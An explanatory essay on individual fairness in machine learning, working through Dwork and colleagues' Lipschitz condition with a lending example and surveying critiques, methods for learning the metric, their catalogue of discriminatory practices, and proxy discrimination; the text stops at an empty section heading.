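D is the statistical distance between two sets of probabilities. To calculate it, take the difference between the two people's chances of each outcome, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total. For a loan that the lender either grants or refuses, this is just the difference between their chances of approval, p(x) and p(y):

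|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Many rules meet this condition, including any rule that gives everyone the same chance. The lender chooses among them according to its own interests, which Dwork and colleagues represent with a loss function L(x, a), the cost to the lender of giving outcome a to applicant x. The lender's problem is then to

minimise the average over all x of Σₐ P(M(x) = a) · L(x, a),

subject to the Lipschitz condition for every pair.

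The loss is a weighted sum of the probabilities, and the constraints can be written as linear inequalities, so this is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers can solve efficiently. The program covers a fixed set of people, so a lender that expects new applicants must also extend the rule to them.

### Three applicants

Suppose Ana and Carl belong to T and Ben belongs to S. Ana and Ben have nearly the same income and debts, so the distance between them is 0.1. Carl's finances are weaker, so he is 0.3 from Ben and 0.4 from Ana. The lender expects to make $800 on a loan to Ana, lose $100 on a loan to Ben because his postcode has a poor repayment record, and lose $600 on a loan to Carl.

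| Chance of approval | Ana | Ben | Carl | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's choice with no condition | 100% | 0% | 0% | $800 |
| Best rule under the condition | 100% | 90% | 60% | $350 |
| Best rule that always refuses Carl | 40% | 30% | 0% | $290 |

The lender would like to approve Ana and refuse the other two. It can't, because the metric ignores postcodes and Ben's chance must be within 10 percentage points of Ana's. If Ana is certain of a loan, Ben must have at least a 90% chance and Carl at least 60%. The lender could refuse Carl, but then Ana's chance could be no higher than 40%, and the lender would make less money. If it expected to lose $800 on Carl instead of $600, the second row's profit would fall to $230 and the third row's rule would be more profitable. The same metric thus allows quite different rules, depending on what the lender wants.

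The condition guarantees similar chances but not similar results. Ben may be unlucky in the draw and be refused a loan while Ana gets one. He would also have trouble proving a violation from the results alone, since he would need to know the probabilities behind them.

The condition would also allow the lender to refuse all three. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, imagines a college admissions system that rejects every applicant, including those who would have done well. It treats similar people similarly, yet the capable applicants can reasonably call it unfair. A lender that wants to make money has little reason to refuse everyone, but it is easier to imagine Fleisher's other example, in which the designers of a risk score for criminal defendants raise everyone's score by the same amount for no good reason. The Lipschitz condition is at most one requirement of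 fairness, because it only compares people with each other.

### Awareness and who sets the metric

The title *Fairness Through Awareness* contrasts with "fairness through blindness", the paper's name for ignoring protected attributes. The awareness is knowledge of who is similar to whom, which the metric supplies. The metric can use any fact relevant to the task, including the protected attribute. In one of Fleisher's examples, a university makes an adjustment that would be impossible without knowing applicants' race. It treats a Black applicant with a score of 1250 on the SAT, an American admissions test, as similar to a white applicant with 1400, because the test may be biased and Black applicants usually have less access to coaching.

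Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to be public and open to continual revision. They expected that a regulator would usually impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They wanted this because they distrusted the decision maker, whom they call the vendor. If the lender set its own metric, it could put everyone in S at distance 1 from everyone in T, and the condition would then let it refuse everyone in S.

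With an outside metric, nobody has to investigate the lender's motives. The lender states its losses, which may reflect market research or prejudice, and a trusted party that holds the applicants' data works out the rule. In the credit card case, the tracking company [x+1] would hold the data and Capital One would be the lender. Dwork and colleagues also saw an advantage for vendors like Capital One, which could pursue profit within the limits without worrying about regulators.

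The Lipschitz condition generalises differential privacy, a standard Dwork had helped develop a few years earlier for publishing statistics from a database without revealing much about anyone in it. Differential privacy requires that two databases differing in only one person's record give nearly the same chances of each published answer. The Lipschitz condition likewise requires that two similar applicants have nearly the same chances of each loan decision.

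### How far apart selection rates can be

Dwork and colleagues also worked out how unequal the selection rates of S and T can be under a rule that meets the condition. The answer depends on the earthmover distance between the groups. Picture S as a heap of earth, spread over the different kinds of applicant in proportion to how common each kind is in S. The task is to rearrange the heap so that it matches T. Moving earth from x to y costs the amount moved multiplied by d(x, y), and the earthmover distance is the lowest possible total cost:

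d_EM(S, T) = min Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y).

Here h(x, y) is the amount moved from x to y, which can't be negative. The amounts leaving x must add up to x's share of S, and the amounts arriving at y must add up to y's share of T.

The theorem assumes that D is the statistical distance. If d obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two people is never greater than the distance by way of a third, then no rule that meets the condition can produce a gap in selection rates larger than d_EM(S, T). If, in addition, no distance exceeds 1, some such rule produces a gap of exactly that size. When D is instead a measure based on ratios of probabilities, Dwork and colleagues proved only the upper limit.

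Any way of moving the earth pairs people in S with people in T. Under the condition, the chances of two paired people can differ by at most the distance between them, so the group averages can differ by at most the average distance across pairs. The pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest upper limit.

In the lender's case, suppose the regulator somehow knows who would repay. It sets the distance between two people to 0 if both would repay or neither would, and to 1 otherwise. In S, 30% would repay, compared with 60% in T. Matching S to T means moving 30% of the earth from "would not repay" to "would repay", a distance of 1. The earthmover distance is therefore 0.30, and the gap in selection rates can reach 30 percentage points. The lender with perfect foresight reaches that limit by approving 30% of S and 60% of T.

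A smaller distance brings the selection rates closer together. If the regulator set the distance between the two kinds of applicant at 0.5, the rates could differ by at most 15 points. A lender with 450 loans would do best by giving those who would repay a 72.5% chance of a loan and everyone else a 22.5% chance. The selection rates would be 37.5% in S and 52.5% in T, and about 124 of the loans would default. At a distance of 0, everyone would have a 45% chance, so the selection rates would be equal. Dwork and colleagues offer a separate scheme for preferential treatment when the metric leaves S and T far apart but a regulator still wants equal rates.

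### The objection that nobody has the metric

The regulator could move the lender from perfect foresight to exact parity by changing one number, and the Lipschitz condition does not determine which number to choose. Ben-David and colleagues say that the approach "outsources" the problem of defining fairness to whoever defines similarity. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged this. They called justifying the metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework and expected that any real metric would be society's best current approximation.

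Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, see a more basic difficulty than a shortage of data. People who disagree completely about what fairness requires can all accept that similar people deserve similar treatment, because they disagree about what makes people similar. Green and Hu think that replacing the principle with a metric hides this dispute behind mathematics. For example, someone who believes that S and T are equal and the records are wrong would put the two groups close together, while someone who trusts the records would not.

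Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, connects this to an old philosophical complaint that Aristotle's rule of treating like cases alike is "empty". Two applicants from different groups count as alike only if we have already decided to disregard their groups, and the rule gives no reason to do so. Binns imagines a college panel concluding that hardship lowers one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points. The panel can adjust the metric to treat a 1500 from that group like a 1600 from the other. A panel that attributed the difference to personal choices would make no adjustment, and both panels could satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

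Binns concludes that individual and group fairness need not conflict, because both can express the same moral view. If that is right, supporters of blindness and supporters of parity can't use the metric to settle their argument, because each side would build its own position into it. Binns adds that the individual approach still relies on generalisation, since it gives two people with the same recorded features the same chances, however much their lives differ in unrecorded ways.

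Fleisher uses the same kind of argument to deny that the condition can define fairness. One university marks Black applicants down because racism on its campus makes them less likely to graduate, and another marks them up to correct for bias in the test. A suitable metric would allow either policy, so we need a prior moral judgment to tell them apart. Fleisher still accepts that a metric might be a useful way to collect such judgments and apply them consistently.

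The argument succeeds against the condition as a definition, but is much weaker against it as a procedure. Lenders already use credit scores to compare people, and colleges use combinations of grades and test results. Dwork and colleagues wanted organisations to publish these metrics, which would at least let outsiders see and challenge the moral judgments in them.

Fleisher's argument from incommensurable values, meaning values with no common scale, is less convincing. An admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points. The committee agrees that her application has improved but still can't decide. Fleisher infers that Bridget must be exactly as far from an ideal applicant as Claire is, both before and after the retake, which is impossible because the retake moved Claire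 closer. But the argument treats distance from an ideal applicant as a measure of merit, and the Lipschitz condition doesn't require one. The committee could put Bridget at 0.05 from Claire both before and after the retake without contradiction, because that distance only limits how much the two women's chances of admission may differ.

Eva (2024) argues in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* that if a regulator tried to avoid moral argument by basing the metric on the features a second algorithm found most predictive of repayment, somebody would have to check whether that algorithm was fair. Using the Lipschitz condition for this check would, Eva argues, start an infinite regress. Equally accurate models may also rely on different features and so produce different metrics.

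Eva prefers a group test called base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. For the lender, that difference is 30 points, which is also the earthmover limit when applicants who would repay are at distance 1 from those who would not. Base rate tracking doesn't require judging which individuals are similar, but it is unreliable if the base rates come from faulty repayment records. It also doesn't detect a lender swapping the scores of a strong and a weak applicant within S, so Eva would combine it with other group tests.

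### Learning the metric from human judgments

The most developed reply to the objection is to ask people which cases are similar. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) assumes a fair-minded "arbiter" who can recognise similar cases without being able to state a formula. The arbiter is asked whether one person is more like a second person or a third, which is fairly easy to answer, and exactly how far apart two people are, which is hard to answer consistently.

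Asking the hard question about all 1,000 of the lender's applicants would mean 499,500 pairs. Ilvento's method picks one representative applicant, r, and uses the easy questions to sort everyone else by distance from r. This takes roughly 10,000 comparisons. A much smaller number of hard questions then attaches distances to the sorted list. The estimated distance between x and y is

|d(r, x) − d(r, y)|,

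which is never more than the true distance if the answers are exact. An underestimate can't cause unfairness, because it only makes the condition stricter. It can cost the lender a lot, though. Two very different applicants who happen to be equally far from r would appear identical, so the lender would have to give them the same chance. Using several representatives reduces this problem.

Ilvento's main results assume a single arbiter, or arbiters who all agree, and consistent answers. A looser version allows limited errors and lets the arbiter call some comparisons too close to decide. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, need only the easy questions and allow for mistakes, which they assume are more common when the two distances are nearly equal. They prove that their estimate approaches the true metric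 as the number of people in the data grows, provided the metric is a weighted distance between people's recorded features.

They also trained classifiers to be fair by the estimated metric, using data on employment, credit card default and diabetes, among other subjects. In each test, they generated the "true" metric at random and a computer simulated the answers. When they checked the classifiers against the true metric, the measure of fairness changed by less than 1%. The tests show that the method can recover a metric that exists, but not whether real people share one.

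Shah's *Elicited Adaptation* (2026) put such questions to real people, using profiles of American defendants from data on COMPAS, a score that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Ten annotators judged whether the defendants in each of 500 pairs were similar, with one set of pairs for Black defendants and another for white defendants. Agreement among the annotators was 0.55 and 0.51 respectively, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An earlier paper, *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), tested several learning algorithms on human judgments about predictions of reoffending.

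Shah then asked 30 Black and 30 white respondents how large a gap in risk scores was acceptable between similar defendants. By one estimate, the typical limit was 0.039 among Black respondents and 0.063 among white respondents. In a second estimate, the panels were too small to rule out that the two populations have the same limit. If the difference is real, the choice of panel would change what the condition requires.

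The panels also compared defendants only within each racial group. As Shah notes, constraints based only on such comparisons would allow a score of 0 for everyone in one community and 1 for everyone in another. In the lender's case, they would allow a 90% chance for everyone in T and none for anyone in S. Comparisons between groups matter most for discrimination, and Dwork and colleagues had already suggested that these would need more human insight than comparisons within groups.

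In another test, Shah moved every score nine-tenths of the way to one half. Violations of the condition fell from 22% of the tested pairs to none, but every score stayed on the same side of one half, so a court using that threshold would have made the same decisions. The condition protects people only when it applies to their chances of each outcome, as Dwork and colleagues intended, and not just to a score that somebody later compares with a threshold.

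Asking more people would reduce random mistakes, but Fleisher points out that it wouldn't remove a prejudice that most of them share. If nine in ten loan officers wrongly think people from a certain postcode are unreliable, a larger panel will make the same error with more confidence. Fleisher would therefore check a learned metric against group tests such as parity, which can reveal a bias that no single comparison makes obvious.

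### Managing without a complete metric

Some methods need much less information than a similarity score for every pair of people. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) notes that experts find it hard to say how similar two people are, but much easier to say who is equally deserving. It records these judgments as links between people and needs them for only a small sample of the training data. *FairExpand* (2025) also uses partial information about similarity, for data in which people are connected in a network.

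Olson and colleagues describe other ways to rely less on the metric. A 2018 method by Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum queries it only a few times. Another, by Stephen Gillen and co-authors in the same year, relies on an arbiter who points out unfair decisions as they happen. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) notes that methods like Gillen's in effect learn a metric while enforcing it, so they still depend on the arbiter's judgment.

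Partial information protects only the pairs it covers, so the lender can still treat any other pair as it likes. But it requires much less agreement. People who would never agree on a metric for all 1,000 applicants might still agree that Ana and Ben are nearly alike as borrowers, and that would be enough to stop a lender from approving Ana and refusing Ben because of his postcode.

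## Dwork's catalogue of six evils

A rule that stopped the lender from approving Ana and refusing Ben because of his postcode would prevent one familiar kind of discrimination. Dwork and colleagues listed six kinds in an appendix called "Catalog of Evils": blatant explicit discrimination, discrimination based on redundant encoding, redlining, cutting off business with a segment of the population in which the protected group is over-represented, the self-fulfilling prophecy, and reverse tokenism.

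The appendix lists behaviours that a definition of fairness should rule out, but does not define them formally. The paper's introduction also lists six, with some differences. It omits blatant explicit discrimination and adds reverse redlining, which the appendix never describes. Reverse redlining usually means targeting a neighbourhood with worse products instead of refusing to serve it. The introduction also replaces the self-fulfilling prophecy with the broader idea of doing business with the "wrong" subset of S, possibly to prove a point. The two lists read more like collections of examples than an attempt at a complete classification.

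### Open discrimination and its disguises

Blatant explicit discrimination means testing for membership in S and giving members a worse outcome. The hostile manager did this by turning away 30 people in S who would have repaid and giving their loans to people in T who would default. A rule with no field for group membership can't test for it, so blindness is a reliable defence. Parity is a weaker defence, because the manager could openly sort applicants by group, choose carefully in T and at random in S, and still select both groups at equal rates.

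Discrimination based on redundant encoding replaces the explicit test with one that is equivalent in practice. Suppose the lender buys a browsing-history score that flags 480 of its 500 applicants in S and only 20 of the 500 in T, and refuses everyone it flags. This rule never mentions group membership, but it caps S's selection rate at 4%. Dwork and colleagues call this a successful attack on blindness. They doubt, for example, that deleting the sex and sexual-interest fields from a Facebook profile would hide that a man is gay, since an informal study had predicted this from the preferences of his male friends. Parity would rule out the browsing-history rule, because S would need a selection rate of 45%.

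Redlining is the best-known case of redundant encoding. The appendix uses the definition from an encyclopedia article by D. Bradford Hunt: arbitrarily denying or limiting financial services to particular neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or are people of colour. In the earlier postcode example, a lender that redlined the first postcode would refuse 450 people in S and 50 in T. If repayment within each group doesn't depend on postcode, 165 of those 500 people would have repaid, including 30 in T who were refused because most of their neighbours are in S.

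Blindness allows redlining because postcode is a permitted feature. Parity prevents it in this example because the lender must make 225 loans to S, and only 50 people in S live outside the redlined area. If only 200 of the 500 people in S lived in that area, the lender could refuse them all and still meet parity by making 225 loans to the other 300. Parity in approvals also does not prevent reverse redlining. The lender could approve 45% of each group but offer S only the expensive loan. This would violate parity only if the test also covered loan type.

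Cutting off business with a segment in which S is over-represented generalises redlining. The segment need not be a neighbourhood, and S need not be a majority of it. If S were a tenth of the population, a segment that was 15% S would count. The lender might, for example, refuse everyone who rents their home. If 240 applicants in S and 160 in T are renters, this cuts off 48% of S and 32% of T.

This entry is much too broad if taken literally. The lender with perfect foresight refuses 550 people, of whom 350 (64%) belong to S, so it has cut off a segment in which S is over-represented. It could avoid this only by approving S at least as often as T, which is parity in one direction, yet Dwork and colleagues reject parity as a definition of fairness. They presumably meant segments that a lender cuts off without good reason, since Hunt's definition of redlining includes the word "arbitrarily",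 but the entry doesn't include that condition. Deciding which reasons are good would again require judging who is similar to whom.

### The self-fulfilling prophecy

The remaining two evils both produce misleading evidence. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, the lender chooses the wrong members of S, who then fail to repay and give the whole group a bad record. Suppose parity requires the lender to make 225 loans to S. It can choose the borrowers in several ways.

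| How the lender chooses 225 borrowers in S | Number who repay | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 who would repay, plus 75 others | 150 | 67% |
| At random | 67 or 68 | 30% |
| Only people who would default | 0 | 0% |

All of these choices satisfy parity. In T, the lender chooses its 225 borrowers from the 300 who would repay, so T's repayment rate is 100%. At the next review, a manager can cite the two groups' repayment records to argue that lending to S wastes money.

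The last row of the table is the malicious version, or close to it. Dwork and colleagues describe a vendor willing to lose money now to justify discrimination later. They call the tactic senseless, but argue that a definition of fairness that permits something so pernicious must be weak. They give no example of a company that has done this.

The careless version, in which the vendor selects members of S at random, seems much more likely. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky told Dwork and her co-authors about a variant in hiring. Auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, but the firms take less care to invite the strongest ones. The firms meet their interview targets and then hire few of those candidates.

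The random draw's 30% repayment rate is S's true base rate, and a random draw in T would have produced 60%. The comparison is misleading because the lender selected borrowers carefully in T but not in S. An honest lender could correct this by comparing borrowers selected in the same way, but the malicious lender's figure of 0% is worthless as evidence about S. Either way, the record is hard to correct once the lender has acted on it, because a lender learns about repayment only from people who get loans. The 2016 lecture *Fairness in Machine Learning (or Fairness by Design)* makes this point about data in general: limiting contact with a group can deny its members the chance to show that they are exceptions to an apparent trend.

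The borrowers are also worse off. A random draw refuses about 82 of the 150 people in S who would repay and lends to about 157 who will default. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) points out that a refusal may lower a person's credit score slightly, but a default lowers it much more. Enough defaults would therefore reduce S's average score, and other lenders would see the lower scores too.

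Careful selection avoids most, but not all, of this harm. Even among the best 225 borrowers in S, only 67% repay, against 100% in T, because parity requires 75 loans to people who will default. *Delayed Impact* recommends lending more to the protected group than a profit-maximising bank would, while avoiding loans to people who are unlikely to benefit. In the example, 150 loans are enough to cover everyone in S who would repay, so following that advice would mean stopping there and giving up parity.

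*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) suggests that examining final outcomes is enough to catch a self-fulfilling prophecy. This works in the interview example, where an auditor who counted hires would notice the gap, but not in the loan example, where the lender already makes 225 loans to each group.

### Reverse tokenism

Tokenism usually means accepting one member of a minority for show, whereas reverse tokenism means rejecting one strong member of the majority for show. Dwork and colleagues thought of reverse tokenism while imagining how a bank might answer an applicant who says, "The bank denied me a loan because I am a member of S." The bank could point to an obviously better-qualified applicant from T whom it had also refused.

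Suppose the hostile manager has refused 30 people in S who would repay. The manager also refuses Ana, the strongest applicant in T, and gives her loan to someone else in T. The lender loses the $800 it expected to make on Ana, but the manager can cite her refusal in response to all 30 complaints. The selection rates stay at 24% for S and 66% for T.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* argues that the tactic would fail in an American court, because disparate impact depends on rates and one refusal hardly changes a rate. Under the four-fifths rule, T's selection rate would have to fall from 66% to 30% for S's 24% to be acceptable, so the manager would need to refuse 180 more people in T. Refusing them because they belonged to T would be disparate treatment. This argument seems right for a lender whose selection rates are far apart. It is less reassuring if the lender meets parity by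 approving the wrong people in S, because a court would then have no reason to look beyond the rates, and Ana's refusal might satisfy someone who complained.

Blindness offers little protection against reverse tokenism. Someone who knows which group Ana belongs to can write a rule that refuses her because of some unusual combination of permitted features, without using group membership as an input.

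### The evils against the three definitions

Dwork and colleagues claim in their introduction that the Lipschitz condition "interdicts" the practices on its list. They argue that the condition is a hard constraint, so whatever the vendor believes or wants, it can't discriminate between people the metric treats as similar. The table compares the condition with blindness and parity.

| Evil | Blindness | Demographic parity | Lipschitz condition |
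|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant explicit discrimination | Stops it, because the rule has no group field to test | Partly stops it: selection rates must match, but the lender can choose with care in T and at random in S | Stops it if the metric puts equally reliable people in S and T close together |
| Redundant encoding | Fails, because the substitute test uses permitted features | Stops it from lowering S's overall selection rate, but not from guiding who in S gets a loan | Stops it if the metric ignores the substitute |
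| Redlining | Fails, because postcode is a permitted feature | Partly stops it: the lender can refuse one district and make up S's numbers elsewhere | Stops it if the metric ignores postcode |
| Cutting off a segment where S is over-represented | Fails, because the segment need not be defined by group | Partly stops it: the lender can again make up the numbers elsewhere | Fails if the metric puts the segment far from everyone else |
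| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Fails if a proxy lets the lender choose less carefully in S | Fails, because it counts loans and ignores who gets them | Stops it if the metric compares people in S accurately with people in T |
| Reverse tokenism | Fails, because permitted features can single out one person | Fails, because one refusal hardly changes a rate | Stops it if the token applicant closely resembles people who are approved |

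The Lipschitz condition does best in the table, but each of its successes depends on the metric. For redlining, the argument is convincing as long as the metric ignores postcodes, as it did for Ana and Ben. If the metric includes postcodes, perhaps because a house's value affects the security for a loan, some of the old discrimination could return.

Within S, the condition does not necessarily prevent the self-fulfilling prophecy. Dwork and colleagues say it does so by ruling out arbitrary distinctions between protected individuals, but a random draw makes no distinctions within S, since everyone has a 45% chance of a loan. Even choosing only people who would default can satisfy the condition within S. Suppose the distance is 0 between two people who would both repay or both default, and 1 otherwise. The lender could give a 64% chance to each of the 350 people in S who would default and no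 chance to the 150 who would repay. People at distance 0 would have the same chance of a loan, and the condition places no limit on how differently the lender treats people at distance 1.

The condition limits the size of a difference in treatment, but not its direction. If a lender reversed every applicant's chance of approval, so that 90% became 10%, the gap between any two people would stay the same. A measure of quality would at least show which of two applicants should have the better chance. Dwork and colleagues note in passing that a credit score looks more like such a measure than a measure of similarity, but that the interpretation becomes less clear when a metric combines several attributes.

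Eva suggests also requiring the inverse Lipschitz condition, under which two people's chances must differ by at least the distance between them. This would forbid a random draw in S, because the draw gives people who would repay and people who would default the same chance. The condition would not settle which group should have the higher chance.

The comparison between groups prevents the self-fulfilling prophecy. Under the random draw, someone in S who would repay is less likely to get a loan than an equally reliable person in T. Under the malicious rule, the person in S has no chance of getting one. If the metric puts these two people at distance 0, both rules break the condition. The lender could comply by choosing just as badly in T, but that would be very expensive. The protection therefore depends on the distances between people in different groups, which are the hardest to judge.

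The condition protects Ana from reverse tokenism if the lender approves other people in T with almost the same finances, because the lender must then give her some chance of approval too. The condition would not protect an applicant so strong that nobody else is close.

Random selection also means that even an honest lender will refuse many strong applicants. If 300 people in T each have a 75% chance of a loan, about 75 of them will be refused, and the lender could show any of them to a disappointed applicant in S. Those refusals would not show whether the lender had discriminated.

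### The hostile advertisement

The most serious counterexample to the claim comes from Dwork and colleagues themselves. Its protected group is 10% of the population, a smaller share than the lender's. The metric sorts people into two very tight, very widely separated clusters that roughly follow credit scores. In a population of 1,000, the numbers would be as follows.

| | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Low-credit cluster | 90 | 90 |
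| High-credit cluster | 10 | 810 |

An advertiser offers good loan terms to everyone in the high-credit cluster and worse terms to everyone in the low-credit cluster. Dwork and colleagues grant that this seems fair in one way, since people more able to repay get the better offer. The practice satisfies the Lipschitz condition because the advertiser treats everyone within a cluster identically.

Now suppose the advertiser dislikes S. It replaces the worse offer with a hostile message meant to drive customers away. Everyone in the low-credit cluster leaves, which removes 90 of the 100 people in S (90%) but only 90 of the 900 in T (10%). The condition still holds, because the advertiser treats everyone within a cluster identically.

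This is a case of cutting off a segment in which S is over-represented, since S makes up half of the low-credit cluster but a tenth of the population. Dwork and colleagues accept the conclusion, writing that the condition "may fail to prevent some of the unfair practices" when S and T are relatively far apart. The claim in their introduction is therefore too strong.

The condition allows the switch because it compares people's chances of receiving each outcome, regardless of how bad the outcomes are. For the same reason, a rule that satisfies the condition still satisfies it after any further step that depends only on the rule's outcome. Dwork and her co-authors list this as an important feature. Replacing a poor loan offer with an insult is such a step.

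Moving the clusters closer together would reduce the damage without removing it. At a distance of 0.2, the advertiser could show the hostile message to 20% of the low-credit cluster and nobody else. It would lose 18% of S and 2% of T.

A regulator could also approve the possible outcomes in advance and allow only genuine loan offers. That would prevent the insult, but perhaps not an offer so bad that nobody would accept it. Blindness wouldn't help, because the advertiser never needs to know who belongs to S.

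Parity would stop the advertiser from driving away 90% of S unless it also drove away 90% of T. But combining parity with the Lipschitz condition creates a different problem if everyone in S is in the low-credit cluster. The advertiser must treat the neighbours of S in T the same way as S, and parity then requires the rest of T to receive the same mix of offers on average. The advertiser can therefore no longer use credit scores to set the cluster's chances of a good offer, as it wanted to.

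Dwork and colleagues therefore propose a compromise for cases in which S and T are far apart. It keeps parity, and it keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group but relaxes it between groups. The data owner first matches people in S with people in T so that the total distance between matches is as small as possible. The owner then works out a fair rule for T alone and gives each person in S the average of their matches' chances.

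In the lender example, the compromise offers some protection against the self-fulfilling prophecy. All 150 people in S who would repay are matched with people in T who would repay. T has 300 such people, so the data owner must match the other 150 with the 350 people in S who would default. If the lender gives the 300 in T a 75% chance of a loan, the 150 in S also get a 75% chance, and the 350 get about 32% each. S receives 225 loans, and half of them are repaid. That is worse than the 67% from careful selection but much better than the 30% from a random draw, and the lender cannot choose the wrong people on purpose.

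### Uses and gaps

The catalogue is most useful as a set of test cases. Anyone who proposes a definition of fairness can ask, for each of the six evils, whether a hostile lender could commit it and still satisfy the definition. Asking this about parity shows, without any mathematics, that parity permits the self-fulfilling prophecy, and asking it about the Lipschitz condition leads to the hostile advertisement. This is a sensible way to test a rule that a distrusted company must follow.

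But some entries overlap, and without formal definitions nobody can prove that a rule prevents them all. Subset targeting, in which a lender mistreats part of S while the totals match, appears in the body of the 2011 paper but not in the appendix. A longer list would also have gaps. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair.

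The catalogue's larger omission is bad data. *Fairness in Machine Learning (or Fairness by Design)* gives a rival list of the ways data mining discriminates, organised by the stages of building a model. Without any ill intent, an analyst may choose a poor target to predict, collect a skewed sample, learn from prejudiced past decisions, use features that are too coarse, or rely on proxies. The lecture adds "masking", in which a prejudiced decision-maker does any of these deliberately, for example by collecting data that will make a group look bad.

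Only proxies and masking have much in common with the six evils. A lender whose files omit loans made within immigrant communities may refuse 75 reliable people in S without trying to disguise anything or prove a point. Its conduct fits the catalogue only if "cutting off a segment" is read very broadly.

In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) later extended the work to systems in which several decisions interact. They consider two advertisers competing for one space on a web page, which is shown to a woman and a man equally qualified for a job. An employer has an 80% chance of bidding to show each of them its job advertisement. A household-goods company has a 70% chance of bidding for the woman and a 20% chance of bidding for the man, and it wins whenever both companies bid. The woman therefore sees the job advertisement 24% of the time and the man sees it 64% of the time,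 although the employer treated them identically and the other company may have good evidence that they shop differently.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that such failures are possible for any two tasks with non-trivial metrics, no matter how the website breaks ties. As a simple remedy, they propose picking one of the two advertisers at random for each visitor before either bids. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, the woman and the man both see the job advertisement 40% of the time.

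*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) includes a second "Catalog of Evils" in an appendix. It concerns decisions made in stages, such as hiring people into teams and later awarding bonuses. In "packing", a company puts its most talented minority recruits in the same team so that they can support each other, but they must then compete with each other for that team's bonuses. In one illustration, Alice and Frank are equally qualified, and each team of five has a bonus pool of 100. Alice ties with a colleague for the top rank in her team and gets 35, while Frank is the sole top-ranked member of his team and gets 57.

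"Splitting" does the opposite, by making each talented minority recruit the only strong member of a team. This backfires if the company pays everyone in a team the same bonus, based on the team's average performance. Alice then gets 60 and Frank gets 40. In "adversarial ranking", a hostile company pairs almost every minority recruit with a slightly better majority colleague, so that the colleague gets the promotion. An auditor who compared the teams' average quality would notice nothing wrong.

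A company can do all of this while satisfying the Lipschitz condition both when it hires and when it compares people within each team. Dwork and colleagues show that it can instead choose teams in a way that stays fair under many later bonus policies, if whoever designs the hiring stage knows which kinds of policy the company might adopt.

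## Whether removing the attribute stops discrimination by proxy

A lender banned from using race can still redline because a postcode can replace the deleted field. Postcodes are an unusually strong proxy, though, and a regulator could tell the lender to drop them too. The effect of removing race is harder to determine when no single feature reveals much about anyone's group.

### One strong proxy or many weak ones

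The lender's applicants live in two postcodes, north and south. The north contains 450 of the 500 applicants in S and 50 of the 500 in T. If the lender had money for 500 loans and approved everyone in the south, it would approve 10% of S and 90% of T. Openly refusing everyone in S would make those rates 0% and 100%, so selecting by postcode alone produces most of the same disparity.

Many weak features can have the same effect. Suppose the lender's file contains a long list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether an applicant has visited a certain website. The answer to each is yes for 60% of people in S and 40% of people in T, so guessing an applicant's group from one answer is right 60% of the time. Suppose also that the facts are independent within each group, so that knowing one answer doesn't help to predict another once the group is known. An analyst guesses that an applicant belongs to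 S if most of the answers are yes.

| Number of features | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 51 | 93% |
| 101 | 98% |

The guesses improve because the gap between the groups' averages grows faster than the chance variation within each group. With 25 features, people in S average 15 yes answers and people in T average 10, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 in each group. With 101 features, the averages are about 61 and 40, but the standard deviation has only doubled, to 4.9.

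Real features overlap, so they add less information than independent ones would. If all 101 features were copies of one another, the analyst would still be right only 60% of the time. A browsing history with thousands of entries may contain far fewer independent clues, and the analyst can find out how much a particular file reveals only by measuring it.

The lender's algorithm can use these clues without guessing anyone's group. Suppose everyone in S has a 30% chance of repaying and everyone in T has a 60% chance, whatever their features. With one feature, the best blind score is 0.42 for applicants who answer yes and 0.48 for those who answer no. With 25 features, an applicant with 15 yes answers has an 88% chance of belonging to S and scores 0.33, while one with 10 yes answers scores 0.57. As features accumulate, most scores approach 0.30 or 0.60, the scores a lender would give if it used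 group membership openly.

### The same rule without the attribute

When the features reveal group membership perfectly, deleting the attribute changes nothing. Let z be an applicant's group, x everything else in the file, and f(x, z) any rule that uses both. If some function g works out the group from the other features, so that z = g(x), then the lender can define a new rule:

h(x) = f(x, g(x)).

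The rule h has no field for group, but it gives every applicant the same decision as f. For example, f might require an income of $30,000 from people in T and $60,000 from people in S. The blind rule h first infers the applicant's group from x and then applies the same two thresholds.

If g is imperfect, f and h can differ only for the people it misclassifies. With the 101 weak features, that is about 2% of applicants, so h matches f for at least 98%.

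A common test for bias is to change a person's protected attribute, hold everything else fixed and check whether the decision changes. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) prove that whenever a proxy exists, there are two rules that make the same decision about every real person, although one passes this test and the other fails. The rules differ only for combinations of features that no real person has.

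Sonna and Grastien give an example from German credit data in which no woman was both single and borrowing to buy a car, so those two facts together identify an applicant as a man. The explanation for one applicant's good credit rating, whom they call Yahya, included both facts. It didn't mention gender, but in that data it could apply only to men. They therefore count a decision as biased if every sufficient explanation for it either uses the protected attribute or fits only one group.

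### How a proxy gets into a decision

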